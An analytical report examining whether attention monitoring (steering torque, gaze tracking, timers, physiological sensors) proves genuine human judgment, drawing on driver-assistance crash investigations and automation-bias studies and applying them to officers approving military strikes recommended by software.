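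Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". The 20 crashes are weak evidence about the remedy, because NHTSA's letter does not give crash rates with and without it. The test with the obscured camera is stronger evidence, but only that the remedy did not make the first warning come sooner when a driver covered the camera.

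Most of Tesla's side of the argument is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that the company sought confidential treatment for its entire first response, so there is no public version. NHTSA does not appear to have published a result, and the public record doesn't show whether the query is still open.

NHTSA's public *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99% of those recalled, had received the software by late January 2026. That figure measures delivery, and a regulator who took it as proof that drivers are attentive would repeat, on a larger scale, the mistake of treating torque on the steering wheel as proof of attention.

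### What drivers learn in a month

Crash files cover only the time around a crash, but in 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a study of how people adapt to attention reminders over time. Fourteen people each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for about a month while researchers recorded their behaviour.

The drivers covered more than 12,000 miles in total with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers typically responded within about three seconds, mostly by nudging the wheel, which usually stopped the warning from escalating.

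As the weeks passed, fewer warnings escalated, but the drivers spent more of the time around each warning looking away, doing something else or keeping their hands off the wheel. They had learned how the warning sequence worked and how long they could wait before responding.

With only 14 drivers and one model of car, the study can't establish how common this is. It also can't fully separate learning to satisfy the reminders from learning to trust the steering, which may make a driver less attentive whatever the reminders do. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use an attention log as evidence, because the drivers seemed to be improving when judged by escalated warnings alone.

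### Sleeping drivers and hands-free cars in 2026

Newer systems rely more on cameras, and Tesla now monitors the driver's head and eyes as well as the steering wheel. Its Full Self-Driving system is also more capable than the early versions of Autopilot, but it still requires constant supervision.

In September 2026 NBC reported finding 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Seventeen were from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The Russian summary adds that NBC found 13 cases of California drivers being fined for this kind of conduct. One owner who admitted to sleeping at the wheel explained that the system had got better, which fits Puscas's point that supervision gets harder as the machine improves.

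Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois congressman, asked the Transportation Secretary whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reported that he wanted answers by 30 September.

Forty-three videos are weak evidence of how often people sleep at the wheel, and a passing motorist's video can mislead. Fox 5 NY's *Is this Cybertruck driver asleep at the wheel?* (2026) describes a clip from May of a white-haired man in a Tesla with his head tilted back, not visibly moving. The clip lasts 27 seconds, which is too short to establish whether he was asleep, ill or joking. A clip can also end before the car has warned the driver, so even footage of a driver who really is asleep does not prove that the monitor missed him. The fines and the owner's admission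 are better evidence than most of the footage.

There are two thorough investigations of crashes involving hands-free driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, completed both in March 2026 and published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both crashes involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and monitors whether they are watching the road.

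In San Antonio in February 2024, one of these cars, a Ford doing nearly 75 mph, hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane at night and killed the Honda's driver. WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve* reports that the Ford's driver was looking for a charging station, and the NTSB thought the navigation display had probably distracted him. A week later in Philadelphia, a speeding Ford hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The Ford's driver was drunk and using a phone. According to the NTSB, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars moments earlier.

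In two fatal crashes in 2024, neither the Ford SUVs nor their drivers braked or steered away. The NTSB found that the monitoring systems had missed glances away from the road (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. If so, the monitoring systems missed those glances while working as Ford designed them to.

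The drivers did not need a weight on the wheel or a covered lens to satisfy the monitor. A gaze monitor has thresholds, and a driver can look away within those limits whether or not she knows what they are. Monitoring gaze instead of steering torque removes the easiest trick, but the log still records whether she met the software's criteria rather than whether she was paying attention.

The NTSB also found that no federal rule requires these systems to record data during a crash. It recommended such a rule and better detection of distraction.

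### The case for monitoring all the same

Defenders of monitoring can accept all this and still argue that warnings make drivers safer. The IIHS drivers responded to warnings within about three seconds. Even a nudge meant only to silence the warning interrupts whatever the driver was reading, and some drivers will glance at the road as they make it.

Cameras also have the advantage that a driver normally has to look at the road to end a gaze warning, which cuts a long glance short, whereas she can stop a torque warning without looking up. Llaneras, Cannon and Green tested gaze prompts of this kind in partially automated driving and reported in 2017 that the prompts helped to reduce long glances away from the road. This is probably the best argument for camera-based systems, since a driver who looks down for ten seconds may never see a hazard. But the result only shows where people look soon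 after a prompt, not whether they keep up the habit for years.

The American investigators seem to think monitoring is worth improving. NHTSA criticised Tesla for having weaker checks than its competitors, and the NTSB asked for better monitors. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, was more critical of driver-assistance systems as a whole. She called them convenience features and said that people who use them are much more likely than others to focus on a phone or a screen. Both views can be right, because monitoring may restore only part of the attention that drivers lose when they use automation.

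A regulator can be satisfied with a warning that makes drivers look up somewhat sooner on average, but an investigator wants to know what one driver was doing at a particular moment. If that driver has learned to look up just long enough to clear the warning, the warning may still have made her a little safer, but its log entry is almost no evidence of whether she was supervising the car.

### How an operator could meet the same kind of test

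There is little public information about whether weapon operators game the measures their superiors apply to them, so the rest of this comparison is an inference from experience with cars.

Suppose that, after a bad strike, an armed force wants proof that its officers review the software's recommendations. It keeps the approve button inactive for the first 30 seconds, requires an eye tracker to record at least three seconds of gaze on the estimate of civilians nearby, and makes the officer type a reason before approving.

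The 30-second rule is a dwell timer, so an officer can satisfy it by waiting. He can open a recommendation, answer a message and click to approve at 31 seconds. If the software lets him open ten recommendations at once, the timers run at the same time and he can approve all ten in about a minute. His log then looks much like that of an officer who spent the whole time examining a picture.

The timer also makes the record less informative. Before the force enforced a minimum, an approval after four seconds would have looked suspicious, and one after four minutes would have suggested some work. Now an officer who would have clicked after four seconds clicks after 31, so the file no longer shows its most useful warning sign.

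The gaze threshold is harder to meet by accident, but an officer can still meet it without thinking. He can look at the number 12 for three seconds without asking himself who the twelve people are. If his unit moves the estimate next to the approve button, perhaps for a good reason such as making it more prominent, every officer will look towards it on the way to clicking. The pass rate will then rise with no change in how anyone reviews a target.

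A mandatory reason can become routine, even though it seems closer to judgment because the officer has to put something into words. After a week, he will probably have a sentence that always works, such as "Valid military objective, expected harm not excessive", which uses the right legal terms and fits almost any attack. A legal adviser may circulate approved wording to keep the files consistent, and then even careful officers will write the same thing. The software might also offer to draft the reason from its own recommendation, and the file would then record the software's text as the officer's reason.

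A reason that gives specific details is more useful. If the officer writes that the lorries outside the building have gone since yesterday, an investigator can check the images. But the officer could have copied that detail from the software's recommendation, so the investigator would also need to know what the software had already shown him.

When recommendations arrive quickly, officers who do the minimum can come out ahead. Suppose 200 arrive during an eight-hour shift and a proper review takes five minutes. A conscientious officer will finish 96 and leave 104 waiting. An officer who spends 45 seconds on each, enough to wait out the timer, look at the number and paste his sentence, will clear all 200 in two and a half hours. Both satisfy all three rules, but if their commander looks mainly at the backlog, the conscientious officer will seem to be doing the worse job.

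The pace of target review is mostly secret. The US military reportedly identified nearly 1,000 targets with a chatbot's help on the first day of its war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. The number of reviewers and the time they spent on each target are not public, so this average doesn't show that anyone rushed. It does suggest that the military would need a large staff to follow a rule requiring several minutes of review per target.

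A unit may relax a rule that gets in the way, much as Tesla's configuration relaxed the hands-on prompt. A commander might reasonably want to waive the timer when the target is a missile launcher about to fire. If officers can apply the waiver themselves, they have an incentive to call more targets urgent, and the log will show that they followed the procedure each time. An investigator would therefore need to know which settings were in force during the strike, who had changed them and why. NHTSA similarly asked Tesla for the reasons for each change to the recall remedy.

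A supervisor could look for gaming in the records of a whole unit. Hundreds of approvals at 31 seconds, or the same sentence in every file, would suggest that officers are doing only what the rule requires. She could also plant test recommendations whose correct answers are known. But a pattern across a unit does not establish what happened in a particular approval, since an officer who usually waits out the timer may have thought hard about that target.

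Officers could be either more or less likely than drivers to game a monitor. They work under discipline, often with colleagues in the room, and may face prosecution for an unlawful attack, all of which could deter them. But some drivers defeat the monitor even though they are risking their own lives, and an officer far from the target mainly puts other people in physical danger.

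## Can an operator watch closely and still not judge?

Most operators probably don't want to cheat. Suppose the officer who approved the strike on the suspected ammunition store looked at the building because he wanted to see it, and an eye tracker recorded his gaze accurately. An investigator could still be wrong to conclude that he had judged the attack, because looking at a picture is only the start of forming a view about it.

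### From looking to deciding

Once the officer looks at the right part of the screen, he still has to notice what it shows. Yesterday three lorries stood outside the building, and today there are none. He can look directly at the empty tarmac and miss the change, because an absence is easy to overlook.

If he does notice, he has to work out what it means. The ammunition may have left with the lorries, or the drivers may have gone to eat. He can also misunderstand the software's confidence score. A score of 90% might mean only that the building resembles the depots in the training data, and he can study it carefully and still believe it gives the chance that the strike is justified.

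The officer then has to consider that the recommendation might be wrong. If he knows that the lorries have gone, he may assume that the software has already allowed for it. Automation bias often takes this form, in which the officer has looked, noticed and understood but has left the checking to the software.

The officer's doubt must also be able to change the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. If the officer's commander overruled his last three rejections, he may keep his doubts to himself and click to approve.

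People don't go through these steps in a fixed order. An officer who has a doubt often looks at the image again, so a gaze log may contain weak evidence of what he was thinking.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed that a driver can pass an attention check and still fail to act. The paper reports three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and kept its distance behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour of nearly perfect automated driving, the car in front swerved and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag.

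In the first experiment, 30 drivers got brief instructions and no attention reminders, and the test car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One looked at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The researchers designed the other two experiments to correct this. The 76 new drivers received a reminder whenever they looked away for too long, and the car did not respond to the obstacle. Sixteen read a two-page manual that stressed their duty to supervise. The other 60 had a training session, usually in a classroom, which taught them that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

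The reminders kept these drivers' eyes on the road 93% of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) drove into the obstacle. Nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, as did seven of the 30 who had the same training but did not have to hold it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later reviewed the videos of the 76 drivers moment by moment in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

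Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers who could see the obstacle but wrongly expected the car to deal with it. They compare this to a badminton match in which the shuttlecock lands between two partners because each has left it to the other. Afterwards, the drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who crashed gave an average of 6.2 and the others 3.8. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the drivers' answers in which 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

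The experiments have limits. There was no other traffic, researchers sat in the back, and the obstacles were soft. Two of the five drivers who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, perhaps because they thought a test track was safe. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced the rating. And 72% of the drivers avoided the obstacle, most without difficulty.

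Gaze still gave some indication of risk. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the same drives, by Tivesten and others, which linked three patterns during the preceding half hour to a higher risk of crashing: a low level of attention to the road, a slow response to reminders, and a gaze that stayed unusually concentrated on the centre of the road. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% had shown the first pattern. The third suggests that more looking was not always better. A log of the whole drive would therefore have revealed more about these drivers than a log of the seconds before impact, though it could only have indicated a higher risk of crashing.

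Automation itself may also make gaze less useful as evidence. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, a driver's eyes no longer guide her hands once the car steers. An officer who only approves or rejects recommendations never has that link between eyes and hands.

These drivers' behavior is only indirect evidence of how weapon operators would behave, but there is reason to worry. Half an hour of good driving was enough for some people to disregard what they had learned in training a few days before. An officer might see weeks of correct recommendations before the first bad one, and by then may disregard a briefing on what the software tends to miss.

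### Looking without noticing

Expectation may not explain every crash on the track. The obstacle was briefly visible on a bend, more than ten seconds before the drivers reached it. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they hadn't noticed it then, although the videos show them looking towards it.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. Training does not prevent it. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

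The study was small, and missing the gorilla was not the same as missing a disease. The result is relevant to targeting because the radiologists were doing their job properly, searching for small white lumps, when they overlooked a large dark shape. An officer whose task is to confirm an ammunition store will look for crates, guards and heavy vehicles. He may look at a line of children's washing on the roof without noticing it. The gaze log would show that he had looked at the washing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that he had known about the children and still approved the strike.

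### Advice on whom to kill

Researchers use simulations to test deference to software because they can't let people approve real strikes. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which members of the public took part in simulated drone warfare after being reminded that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of possible targets for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on every image marked it as showing enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted. They had to remember its symbol and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

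The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. They did not know that its opinions were random.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision on firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
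| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These people did have doubts, but mostly about themselves. In the first experiment, participants who gave way to the robot had started with an average confidence of 49%, compared with 66% for those who held out. Giving way can be reasonable when your memory is vague and your partner seems competent. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were, and since nobody told them which answers were right, they could not discover that its advice was worthless. An officer may be in a similar position if weeks pass before anyone finds out what was in the last building he approved as a target.

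Participants also became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. If officers using a targeting system recorded how sure they were, their answers would partly reflect whether the software had agreed with them.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military target identification, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Participants had to rely on memory, whereas an officer can usually look at the image again. Their mistakes killed no one and carried no risk of a court martial. Real stakes might make an officer more careful, or stress might make him more willing to rely on the machine, and these experiments can't show which.

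This kind of influence can outlast the advice. In one of three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images with help from a biased AI and then without it. They kept making its errors and carried the bias over to ambiguous images. If officers are affected in the same way, an investigator could not assume that an officer judged independently just because the software was off that day.

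### Cadets and the general public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide from a military aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. The samples were representative of all adults in seven countries and of urban adults in China and Russia. In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether its suggestion was right.

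Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means trusting one's own judgment over software despite evidence that the software is more reliable. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make an officer more likely to defer to it than no course would. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the study's knowledge questions correctly, so the finding about people with the most background is less certain than the others.

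A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, May 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

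This result is encouraging for armed forces and counts against the assumption that military habits of obedience extend to machines, but it is modest. The cadets were students who volunteered for a little course credit and had never approved a strike. They took the survey in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, before chatbots were in common use. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and a person who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. The adjusted estimate takes practice scores into account, but such adjustments are seldom perfect.

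Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. In the experiment, the label had no connection with whether the advice was correct, so the cadets were responding to the adviser's reputation. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it might be in service, where a tested system should be right more often. An officer who approves a strike because the system passed its trials is similarly relying on its reputation, and he can do so while watching the screen attentively.

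The experiment did not cover errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The Volvo drivers made a similar mistake. The officer would make an error of omission by missing a school that the software had failed to flag, and the cadets' results do not show how often that would happen.

People may resist a machine more firmly when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Many questioned whether a robot could give moral advice, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot said they had followed it blindly, but few people would describe themselves that way. Those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. A file would not show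 whether such a reason led to the decision or was found afterwards.

### What a passed gaze check is worth

Suppose an investigator has 200 approvals, half of them genuine reviews and half rubber stamps, where the officer approved the recommendation without assessing it. She does not know which are which, but an eye tracker has checked whether each officer looked at the target image and the civilian estimate for long enough. In this invented example, 95% of genuine reviews pass the check, and so do 80% of rubber stamps, since most people look at a screen before they click on it.

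That gives 95 genuine reviews and 80 rubber stamps among the 175 passes. If she picks an approval that passed, the chance it was genuine is 95 in 175, or about 54%. That is up from 50% before she saw the result, so she has learned almost nothing from the log.

Of the 25 failures, five were genuine reviews and 20 were rubber stamps, so if she picks a failure, the chance that it was a genuine review drops to 20%.

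The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

*odds after the check = odds before × (chance of this result if genuine ÷ chance of this result if a rubber stamp)*

For a pass, the fraction is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, which hardly changes the odds. For a failure, it is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, which cuts the odds to a quarter. They differ because an officer can easily look at an image without judging, but can hardly judge from an image he has not looked at.

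Even a failed check is not conclusive, because one in five came from a genuine review in this example. The officer might have studied the same image on a colleague's screen ten minutes earlier, or his glasses might have kept the eye tracker from following his eyes.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Situation | Genuine reviews that pass | Rubber stamps that pass | Chance genuine before | After a pass | After a failure |
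|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 80% | 50% | 54% | 20% |
| A check that rubber stamps rarely pass | 95% | 20% | 50% | 83% | 6% |
| A tracker that often loses the eyes of careful officers | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A unit with a good record | 95% | 80% | 90% | 91% | 69% |
| A unit with a bad record | 95% | 80% | 10% | 12% | 3% |

The investigator would learn most from a check that officers who approve without judging seldom pass. Requiring officers to look for longer is not enough, because some who think quickly will fail the check, and others will learn to look for the required time without judging.

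In the last two rows, the commander's initial estimate matters more than the log. A failed check in a good unit still leaves a 69% chance that the review was genuine, so a commander who punished every failure there would mostly punish officers who had done their job. The experiments on automation bias are relevant to the initial estimate. If trained officers defer less often than the public, she should start with a higher estimate that the review was genuine, but a pass on the gaze check is no stronger evidence than before.

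An officer who habitually keeps his eyes on the screen will pass ten of these weak checks whether or not he is thinking, so the tenth pass adds almost nothing to the first. Ten passes would raise the chance that he is thinking from 50% to about 85% only if they were independent of one another.

The Volvo drivers are a real example of this. Of the 76, 28% crashed. All but one would have passed a check on whether they kept their eyes on the road in the last two seconds. Of those 75, 27% or 28% crashed, depending on whether the driver who looked away crashed.

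### Could pupils or brain activity close the gap?

A supporter of monitoring might reply that gaze is too crude a measure and that better sensors exist. Pupils widen with mental effort. In 1966 Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty found that people's pupils grew larger as they held longer strings of digits in memory and shrank as they recited them. Scalp electrodes can detect electrical rhythms in the brain that tend to change as a task gets harder. Heart rate also varies with effort and stress. An officer who clicks without thinking should, on average, show weaker signs of effort on these measures than one who is weighing a decision.

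A combined measure could improve on gaze alone. If it passed 90% of genuine reviews and only 40% of rubber stamps, a pass would raise a 50% chance that a review was genuine to 69%, and a failure would lower it to 14%. These figures are also invented, however, and there is no public evidence that any system achieves them with weapon operators.

A measure of mental effort does not show what the effort is for. The officer's pupils would widen if he were comparing the civilian estimate with the value of the target, but also if he were working out how to word his report or worrying about his daughter's exam. Brightness can also change the width of a pupil by several millimetres, while mental effort usually changes it by a fraction of one. On a console that switches between sunlit rooftops and dark menus, the software would have to separate the small effect of effort from the much larger effect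 of light.

Experience also makes effort harder to interpret. An officer with years of practice may recognise a decoy at once and reject it with little effort, while a confused beginner strains over the same image and approves it as a target. If the system required a minimum level of effort, the beginner would meet it and the officer would not.

The test-track videos suggest that even a good reading of someone's reactions might miss an important difference. Pipkorn and colleagues noted when each driver first looked surprised, through a change of expression, a fixed stare or a movement. Drivers with high and low trust in the car showed surprise at almost the same moment, typically about seven and a half seconds before the obstacle. But the trusting drivers began to steer only about 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others. A sensor that detected surprise would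 have barely distinguished the two groups. The reading would still have had some value, since among the trusting drivers those who crashed seemed to react later, but that difference was too uncertain for the researchers to rely on.

A device that could read the content of thoughts would provide far better evidence than a wide pupil. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas used recordings of brain activity to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. Each person had to lie in an MRI scanner for about 16 hours to train the system, and could defeat it by thinking about something else. Nothing like that could be used at a weapon console today. If it ever could, an investigator might learn that the officer had thought about the market beside the depot, but she would still have to decide whether he had given it proper weight.

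For now, physiological sensors are more useful for detecting that someone is in no condition to judge than for showing that he did judge. If the recordings suggested that the officer was nearly asleep when he approved the strike, that would be strong evidence against a genuine review. The investigator would still need to find out what the officer had been concentrating on if the recordings suggested intense concentration.

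## Is approving an attack like supervising a car?

Researchers who study how drivers take over from automated cars have found that the timing reveals little about how well the driver took over. A log can show when the car signaled the driver to take over, when the driver first moved the wheel or a pedal, and how the car then moved. A takeover looks like better evidence of judgment than a glance or a wide pupil because the driver has acted, as weapon operators do when they approve or stop an attack.

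### Fast takeovers and good ones

Most of this research concerns SAE Level 3 cars, in which the driver may watch a film until the car asks her to take over. Her "time budget" is the number of seconds between that request and the moment the car reaches a situation it can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than two degrees or a press on the brake pedal of more than 10%. Some researchers end the measurement earlier, when her hands return to the wheel, but Liang and colleagues regard that as closer to a reflex.

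An analysis of 520 takeover cases found that the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Some drivers typically need much longer than the average.

A fast takeover may be a bad one. When drivers have little time to take over, they respond quickly but tend to overreact. Suppose a car signals its driver to take over because a cardboard box is lying in the lane. One driver looks up and immediately brakes hard, and the van behind hits her. Another takes two seconds longer, checks her mirror and steers around the box. A log that ranked them by takeover time would wrongly place the first driver above the second.

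Researchers therefore measure the quality of a takeover separately. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) lists the usual measures, including how sharply the car accelerates or brakes, how far it strays from its lane, how close it comes to a collision and how often it crashes.

The speed and quality of a driver's takeover can vary independently. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study, 30 people took 3.1 seconds on average to react, and neither the visibility nor the behaviour of the car in front significantly changed that time. The risk depended on what they did next, including how long they took to get the car under control and whether they chose a suitable response. *Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance* (2020) cites several studies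 in which the type of task the driver had been doing affected the quality of the takeover but not its speed.

How soon a driver takes control doesn't reliably show how well they understand the situation either. According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but they did not consistently take control sooner or do it better.

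Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure quality. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out. A common one is the shortest time to collision. A higher figure is supposed to be better, but a driver can raise it by braking abruptly.

An officer's response times probably have the same weakness, although this is an inference from cars. An officer who aborts a strike within a second may have recognised a school bus or panicked at a shadow, and one who takes ten seconds may have been slow or careful.

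### When nobody takes over

A missing takeover is even harder to interpret. In road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars that left their lanes issued a takeover request only about half a second beforehand. A log of such a drive might show a request with no response, and a careless reader would blame the driver for the car's failure. A driver may also fail despite paying attention, because drivers differ in ability. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the main factor in whether people avoided a collision when they took over.

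In supervised driving, the car may not detect a problem, in which case it makes no request. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested this with 24 people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car overtook slower traffic on a two-way road and, without warning, steered towards a motorcyclist. The driver had to notice and steer away.

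After each drive, the participants rated how much control they had felt. The researchers expected those who felt more in control to react faster, but they tended to react more slowly. Perhaps they saw no need to hurry, or perhaps those who reacted late didn't realise how close they had come to the motorcyclist. The participants were all young people from the university community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

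Here too, the number of takeovers depends on what counts as one. In the shared mode, the driver and the car steered together, and the researchers counted a takeover each time the two began to pull against each other. In the other mode, the driver took over by pulling hard enough to disengage the automated steering. The researchers recorded more takeovers in the shared mode, but this doesn't necessarily mean that drivers were supervising more closely.

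If a driver goes two hours without taking over, the takeover log is blank whatever the reason. She may have watched the road throughout and rightly seen no need to step in. She may have slept while nothing went wrong. Or she may have noticed a mistake and wrongly expected the car to fix it, like the Volvo drivers on the test track.

### How the tasks differ

No published study seems to compare driving and targeting in detail, so the comparison must be based on what each job requires.

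A driver supervises the car continuously and never makes a single decision to let it keep steering, so a log has to cover the whole journey. An officer approves a strike at a particular moment, which makes it easier to decide what to record. But he may have thought for an hour before clicking, or not at all, and some of the thinking may have taken place in a meeting elsewhere.

The driver, the car's designers and almost everyone else on the road want to avoid a collision, so investigators can treat a crash as a sign that something went wrong and work backwards from it, as NHTSA did with Autopilot. The officer approving an attack intends to do harm. If the target building collapses, the weapon has worked, so the damage doesn't show that anything went wrong.

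A driver who is unsure can usually slow down safely, but a weapon operator who holds fire when unsure may let through a missile that kills the crew of his own ship.

Most hazards on the road are visible. A driver who sees a lorry across her lane does not need to know who owns it or what is inside. The officer can see a lorry clearly and still not know whether it is carrying shells or flour. He has to infer that from an informant's report, an intercepted call or the software's score, and the enemy may be trying to mislead him.

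Traffic rules settle much of what a driver has to do, including stopping at a red light. They leave some things to her discretion, such as how far to stay behind another car in the rain, but a court can compare her choice with known stopping distances. An officer approving an attack has to weigh the civilians he expects to kill against an advantage such as cutting the enemy's only supply road. The law gives him no numerical limit on civilian deaths comparable to a regulator's rule that five seconds is too long to look away from a motorway.

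The two jobs are most alike when the facts change during an attack. Suppose an operator is watching video from a weapon one minute away from a parked lorry, and a full bus pulls up beside the lorry. An investigator could measure how long the operator took to abort after the bus came into view, as NHTSA did with hazards on the road. The hazard is in plain sight and the right response is fairly clear, so an attention log would be useful evidence. The log would not show whether the operator had been right to accept the lorry as a target.

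### Three jobs that an operator may have

How well the comparison with a car fits also depends on the operator's job. He may approve each target, supervise a weapon that attacks unless he stops it, or activate a weapon that then finds its own targets within set limits. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, proposed a scale of human control that includes all three.

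| Operator's job | If he does nothing | Closest equivalent on the road | Fit with supervised driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each target | No attack | Confirming a lane change that the car proposes | Partial |
| Supervises with a veto | The attack goes ahead | Watching a car that steers itself | Best of the three |
| Activates a weapon within limits | The weapon keeps searching and may strike | Deciding where a driverless taxi may run | Poor |

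When an officer must approve each target, no attacks should occur while he is asleep if the software works properly. The main risk is that he approves too readily. Supervised driving offers little experience of this, because drivers mostly let the car continue without having to approve what it does.

The phrase "human in the loop" can make approving an attack sound more like driving than it is. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a typology of control over self-driving cars, it means someone who is driving. Military writers often use it for an officer who approves a machine's recommendations, although he may do no more than click a button.

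An operator with a veto is like a safety driver who can override the car at any time, a role that typology calls "on the loop". Some missile defences work this way, including the Patriot system in the 2003 incidents. The machine acts while the operator watches for errors, and it continues unless he intervenes. Like the driver, he is likely to expect the machine to cope and to find it hard to stay alert when little happens.

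If an operator never uses the veto, the log contains no decision by him, and his superiors would have little except signs of attention to show that he was supervising. The comparison with driving is also imperfect because a driver who takes over can steer the car to safety, whereas an operator who vetoes a shot may still have a missile coming towards him.

Activation is the least like supervised driving. Israel's Harpy NG, for example, can circle for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars and attack one without further instructions. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The operator therefore has to exercise most of his judgment before launch, when he sets the area, the hours and the kind of target. A record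 of those settings, and of what he knew when he chose them, would be more useful than data on where he looked during the flight.

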